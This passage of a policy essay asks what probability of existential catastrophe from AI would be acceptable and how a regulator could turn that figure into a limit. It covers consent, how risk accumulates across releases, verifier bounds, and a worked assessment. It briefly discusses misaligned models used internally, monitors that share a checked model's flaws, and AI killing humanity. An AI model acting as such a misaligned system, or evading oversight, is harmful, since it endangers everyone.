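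Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage, where governments plan for decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today and often leave their debts to future generations.

Both can be right, because caring less about future people is different from not caring at all. Habryka's best example, which separates the two, is a world where everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. On the narrow person-affecting view, the only loss would be to people already alive. Habryka is confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, and that is hard to doubt.

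Another commenter denied that the view is selfish, saying that some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold it because they think helping people means improving existing lives, not creating more. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end. A model based on their interests would have to include those wishes, which would lower the acceptable risk even if future people had no claims of their own.

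Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for hers. But these concerns cancel only if people care about each relative separately. Someone who mainly wants the family to continue has a special reason to fear an event that would kill all of them together.

### Who has to agree

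Bostrom mostly asks what would be best for people, not whether they have agreed to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this omission shockingly elitist. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Häggström does not ask for everyone's consent, because that would give each person a veto. If one person in a million refused, 8,000 people could each stop the project. His 2025 paper explains that informed consent in medicine means a patient can refuse treatment, but nobody can opt out of a technology that affects the whole planet. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto therefore shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition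 was met.

Giving everyone a veto would also assume that refusal is harmless. If building AI would save lives, stopping it harms people who would have accepted the risk, without asking them either. Under the time-of-perils argument, stopping it would also harm humanity as a whole. This is a reason to ask both the people who would accept the risk and those who would refuse it, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide for them.

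Majority consent is more workable but exposes a minority to a risk it rejected, and the division would tend to follow age, health and wealth. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects successful AI to bring. Waiting another year therefore takes almost nothing off that person's life expectancy, and any progress on safety makes the wait worthwhile. If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a risk of about 48%. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier date, and that giving extra weight to the worse-off would make the best date earlier.

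So it matters who decides. Binder warns in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that self-interested actors will accept more risk than humanity should. This applies to individuals too, since an ageing ruler or company founder could have a strong personal interest in hurrying. Bostrom also sees a danger of endless delay, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may choose to wait.

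Yudkowsky and Soares object to appeals to the dying because, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families. The sick might agree, but their interest in living longer cannot be treated as consent, since a dying parent might well put the children first.

Bostrom's surgery comparison is weak on consent, because a surgeon may calculate that an operation would lengthen a patient's life, but the patient decides whether to have it. When Kulveit raised this, Bostrom agreed that the patient would presumably have the final word, and said that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it. He also expects that the actual decision about AI will not come from the most legitimate process. If so, the people making it could easily rely on a calculation that others would benefit instead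 of asking whether they agree.

### Worry about AI and tolerance of risk

Häggström suspects, without survey evidence, that most people would reject the gamble outright. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question bizarre rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

A poll about worry could not test it, because worry depends partly on how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas tolerance is the highest probability they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and would accept 25% may be very worried and still want to go ahead, while someone who puts it at 0.1% and would accept only 0.01% may feel calm and still be opposed. Polls that ask whether AI is developing too fast have a similar weakness, because a person can want slower development without having a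 specific risk limit in mind.

To measure risk tolerance, a survey has to specify the probability, who would die, the benefit and the alternative. The alternative can reverse a person's answer. Someone might accept a 5% risk if the only other choice were never to have advanced AI, but reject it if ten more years of safety work would bring the risk below 2%.

A commenter under Bostrom's paper quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was worded most simply. This finding gives some support to models that treat extinction as a very large number of deaths, but the participants judged how bad extinction would be, not what chance of it they would accept.

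Economists have better measurements of the risks people take with their own lives. Jones uses a value of about $10 million per life, so people want roughly $1,000 to accept a one in 10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, they would each want $100,000 to accept a 1% risk, or two and a half years of average American consumption, and people usually demand more per unit of risk as the risk grows. Old people are cautious too. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But these people were weighing private risks that their families and everyone else would survive. A regulator cannot derive a limit on extinction risk from their answers and would have to ask the public directly.

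## Turning the result into a limit for AI systems

Suppose a regulator consults the public and settles on 1% as the highest transition risk worth taking. A developer then asks to release a model with a 0.9% chance of ending humanity. The 1% has to cover the combined risk from the system that brings lasting safety and every system before it, so the regulator should refuse unless this is nearly the last dangerous system anyone will need to build.

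### How the risk adds up

Premise 3 is that humanity takes the AI risk once. Häggström objected that the risk accumulates if a 2% allowance applies separately to each model. If each of *n* independent releases carries a risk *q*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 2% per release, that chance falls to 49% by the 35th release.

The mistake happens at the first release, because a developer who needs 35 such releases to reach existential security takes on a 51% risk by starting. That total should be compared with the 2%. Someone who considered only the next model would approve all 35. The right test adds the risk of the next system to the risk of every further system that security requires. But a developer who always expects to need just one more model will always pass that test, so the regulator should fix the total risk and the number of systems in advance and not reset either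 after a safe release.

Counting only public releases also misses some of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the kinds of misalignment the company knows about are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report also disclosed an internal model the company does not plan to release. The allowance should include a share for such systems too.

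This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the models fail independently. If all 35 models had the same hidden flaw, either all or none would fail, and the total risk would be only 2%. If half of each model's risk came from a shared flaw and half from flaws of its own, the total would be about 30%. A regulator who cannot tell which flaws are shared can add up the individual risks, because the chance that at least one system fails never exceeds that sum. The sum leaves out catastrophes that need several systems, such as one company's model finding a weakness that another's exploits. Shared flaws also weaken oversight, since a model that checks another's work will miss the mistakes it would make itself.

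All developers have to share one risk allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies. If each company treated 1% as its own allowance, the total risk would be about 11%.

Open-weight models make the sum larger. They trail the best closed models by only months, so a strict limit on the leading company gains little time unless it also applies to the companies behind it.

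*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm from misuse by a factor that depends on how widely people can access the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. If the multiplier for open weights were five, a model that carried a 0.02% risk on the company's servers would carry a 0.1% risk with open weights. The regulator should attribute the risk from all modified versions to the original release, since nobody can count those versions.

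### Dividing the allowance

Dividing 1% equally among 50 independent systems leaves about 0.02% each, or one in 5,000. Twelve companies releasing four models each per year would use nearly all 50 shares in the first year. Over ten years they would release 480 systems, which would lower the limit to about 0.002% each.

If nobody can forecast the number of systems, the regulator could let each one use 2% of the remaining allowance. The first would get 0.02% and the fiftieth about 0.007%, and the total would stay below 1% however many followed. But the last systems, probably the most capable and dangerous, would get the least. A more sensible rule would reserve a large part of the allowance for the system expected to bring security and divide the rest among the systems before it.

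### Which systems can claim it

Under the time-of-perils argument, a risk is acceptable because successful AI lowers the yearly danger from *b* to *a*. Most products leave the danger unchanged, so *a* equals *b* and the acceptable risk, (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *s*), is zero. A better coding assistant may save people a lot of time and money, but its developer cannot justify a risk of extinction by citing pandemics the assistant will not prevent. If a product also helps people misuse biology, it raises *b*, and the case for accepting its risk is even weaker.

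The existential risk from an ordinary product still counts against the allowance, because humanity has to survive that risk to reach security. Any risk the regulator tolerates from such products reduces how much it can accept from the system that could end the danger.

Some systems contribute indirectly, and each justifies roughly as much risk as it removes. A research assistant that lowered the eventual transition risk from 5% to 4.9% would justify about 0.1% risk of its own. A system that only brought the final system a month closer would justify less than 0.01% on Ord's figures, and nothing if humanity would have spent that month waiting for safety work anyway.

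Developers sometimes make a broader claim, that their products keep a careful company at the front. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic made this kind of argument in February 2026, when it dropped an implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It said that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit." Williams and Freund think the problem is real, and they are probably right, but any company can describe itself as the careful one. To earn part of the allowance this way, a company would have to show how much its position lowers the total risk, after counting the risk added by rivals that speed up to catch it.

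A developer who claims the larger share because its system would bring security should have to explain how the system would do that, for example by enforcing a treaty, and which governments have agreed. Two rival developers cannot both count the same safe future as the benefit of their own system.

### Writing the limit into a safety specification

Guaranteed-safe AI offers a way to enforce such a number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They want the specification to express society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. A regulator's limit would enter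 at that point, perhaps in this form:

probability of existential catastrophe within ten years, according to the world model ≤ 0.02%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1. A level 9 verifier establishes an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and a numerical limit requires something close to that.

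Even then, the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. If the model assumes that no employee will connect the system to the internet, the proof does not cover the employee who does. The regulator therefore has to add the chance of such an error:

real risk ≤ proven bound + chance that the world model is wrong.

Suppose the verifier proves a bound of 0.001%, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong. The real risk could then be as high as 1.001%, about fifty times the limit. Most errors would not end in catastrophe, but if one in twenty did, the total risk would still be about 0.05%, or two and a half times the limit. A stronger proof would barely reduce it.

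Small errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A system that acts once an hour for ten years takes 87,600 steps. To guarantee a risk below 0.02%, *ε* would have to be less than about one in 440 million, even with a perfect proof.

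Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong. Stating the assumptions openly helps because other people can then check them, but every version of the model might still leave out the same thing. Human behaviour is especially difficult to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. A very wide set may include behaviour that no system could make safe, but if the set is narrow, somebody will probably do something outside it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

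The specification can also leave something out. Nobody has a formal definition of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so engineers are likely to start with narrower guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would be valuable, but it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the specification. The calculation must also include the chance of a dangerous omission.

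Later work has produced probability bounds for smaller problems. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that bounds the probability that a language model's responses satisfy a chosen property, and tests it on three safety tasks and five open-weight models. The bound does not cover what happens after somebody acts on those responses.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that an agent breaks a policy over a whole sequence of actions. An engineer first tests each tool on representative examples to find an upper limit on how often it fails. The method then calculates the bound from these limits, allowing for tools that tend to fail together. By standard statistics, a tool must pass about 15,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.02% of the time. The method also assumes that an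 attacker's actions do not affect whether tools fail, but a capable hostile AI would try to make them fail.

### Whether anyone has published a limit

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability of existential catastrophe. Other dangerous industries have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A share of the AI allowance equal to a 0.02% risk is twice the British threshold for an unacceptable yearly risk, and an AI catastrophe could kill everyone.

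*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI limits eventually combine a probability with a severity, as aviation's do. Its example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At the time, no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of this kind. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies later that year, every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

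The companies mostly use capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Reaching such a threshold triggers precautions, but the threshold does not limit the risk of catastrophe that remains once they are in place. In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced risk reports that would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main claims in its August report use phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely". The Next Web reports that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether that change crossed any limit. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

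As Anterola and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would use similar figures to decide when the government may block a model. These figures set a threshold for how severe an outcome must be, but they don't limit how probable it may be.

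The gap exists partly because there is no agreed way to measure the probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the nuclear industry's method of combining the probabilities of smaller failures is poorly suited to general-purpose AI, because nobody can list all the important ways such a system might fail.

Developers can also choose what to measure risk against. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two options, a fixed historical standard and marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can let total risk rise unnoticed. If each model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twenty-fifth successor could be almost eleven times as risky as the original.

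### Guarding against convenient inputs

Because the argument can yield almost any limit, people may choose the limit first and then find inputs to match. The regulator can make this harder by fixing *b*, *a*, *s* and the horizon before anyone estimates the risk of a particular system. Otherwise, a developer whose system has a 3% risk only has to persuade the regulator that safety work lowers transition risk by 2% a year instead of 10%. On Ord's figures, that raises the limit from below 1% to above 3%. Changes to the inputs should happen on scheduled dates and apply to every developer.

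The regulator should also publish how the limit varies across each input's plausible range, and state which alternative the calculation assumes. For example, a company that could wait two years should compare going ahead now with waiting, not with a world that never builds AI.

Another check is to apply the same reasoning to a different technology. Suppose a laboratory wants to create dangerous pathogens to develop defences that would permanently end the threat of engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, that threat is about 44% of the non-AI danger. If the alternative were never to do the research, the formula would permit a 44% chance that the research killed everyone. If the laboratory could wait while safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the limit would be about 0.3%. Anyone who would reject a 44% risk from the laboratory should also reject the same calculation from an AI company.

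The inputs should come from people with no stake in the answer. In aviation, the regulator, not the airlines, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. This shows why a developer's own estimate needs an outside check, though it does not mean the risk was high. Häggström argues that developers should have to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. They could supply the evidence about *p* while others set the limit that *p* has to meet.

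The American government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have good reason to be careful about disasters they might have to pay for, but not about extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### A worked assessment

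Suppose an independent panel sets the inputs in advance and assumes that humanity can wait for safer AI. For *b*, it uses Ord's non-AI estimate of 0.077% a year. It assumes that successful AI would remove 90% of that danger, that a serious safety effort would cut transition risk by 10% a year, and that every future year counts equally. The total permitted risk is

*p\** = (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *s*) = (0.077% − 0.008%)/(0.077% + 10.5%) ≈ 0.65%.

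(A cut of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 10.5%.) The panel then changes one input at a time:

| Input | Main value | Range tested | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 0.077% | 0.008% to 0.2% | 0.07% to 1.7% |
| Share of the danger that AI removes | 90% | 50% to 100% | 0.36% to 0.72% |
| Yearly cut in transition risk | 10% | 21% to 0.1% | 0.29% to 39% |
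| Horizon | no limit | 100 years to no limit | 0.60% to 0.65% |

The low background risk comes from the superforecasters, and the high one allows for AI helping people to cause pandemics. The fastest rate of safety progress is the one implied by Greenblatt's estimates. The limit depends most on the rate of safety progress and hardly at all on the horizon. If the panel had instead compared building AI with never building it, the horizon would have mattered much more, because the limit would have been 90% counting all future years but about 3% counting only the next hundred. Changing the first three inputs together gives limits from 0.02% to 67%, and the panel should publish that range alongside its main result.

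The 0.65% allowance still has to cover all systems combined. Suppose the panel expects 50 systems and reserves half the allowance for the one that would bring security. That system may carry a risk of up to about 0.33%, and the other 49 may carry less than 0.007% each, or about one in 15,000.

Now a developer presents the final system with a proven bound of 0.05%. Independent reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the world model or the specification omits something important, and that one in ten such omissions would be catastrophic. This adds 0.5%, for a total of 0.55%, so the system fails. If further work reduced the chance of an important omission to 2%, the total would be 0.25% and the system would pass.

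Not everyone building these systems thinks the risk is close to that low. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one senior researcher's view of AI in general. A transition risk of 10% would be about fifteen times the panel's limit of 0.65%, and safety work that cut the risk by a tenth each year would take about 26 years to reach that limit. The panel could approve immediate deployment at a 10% risk only if it expected safety work to lower the risk by less than about 0.6% a year.
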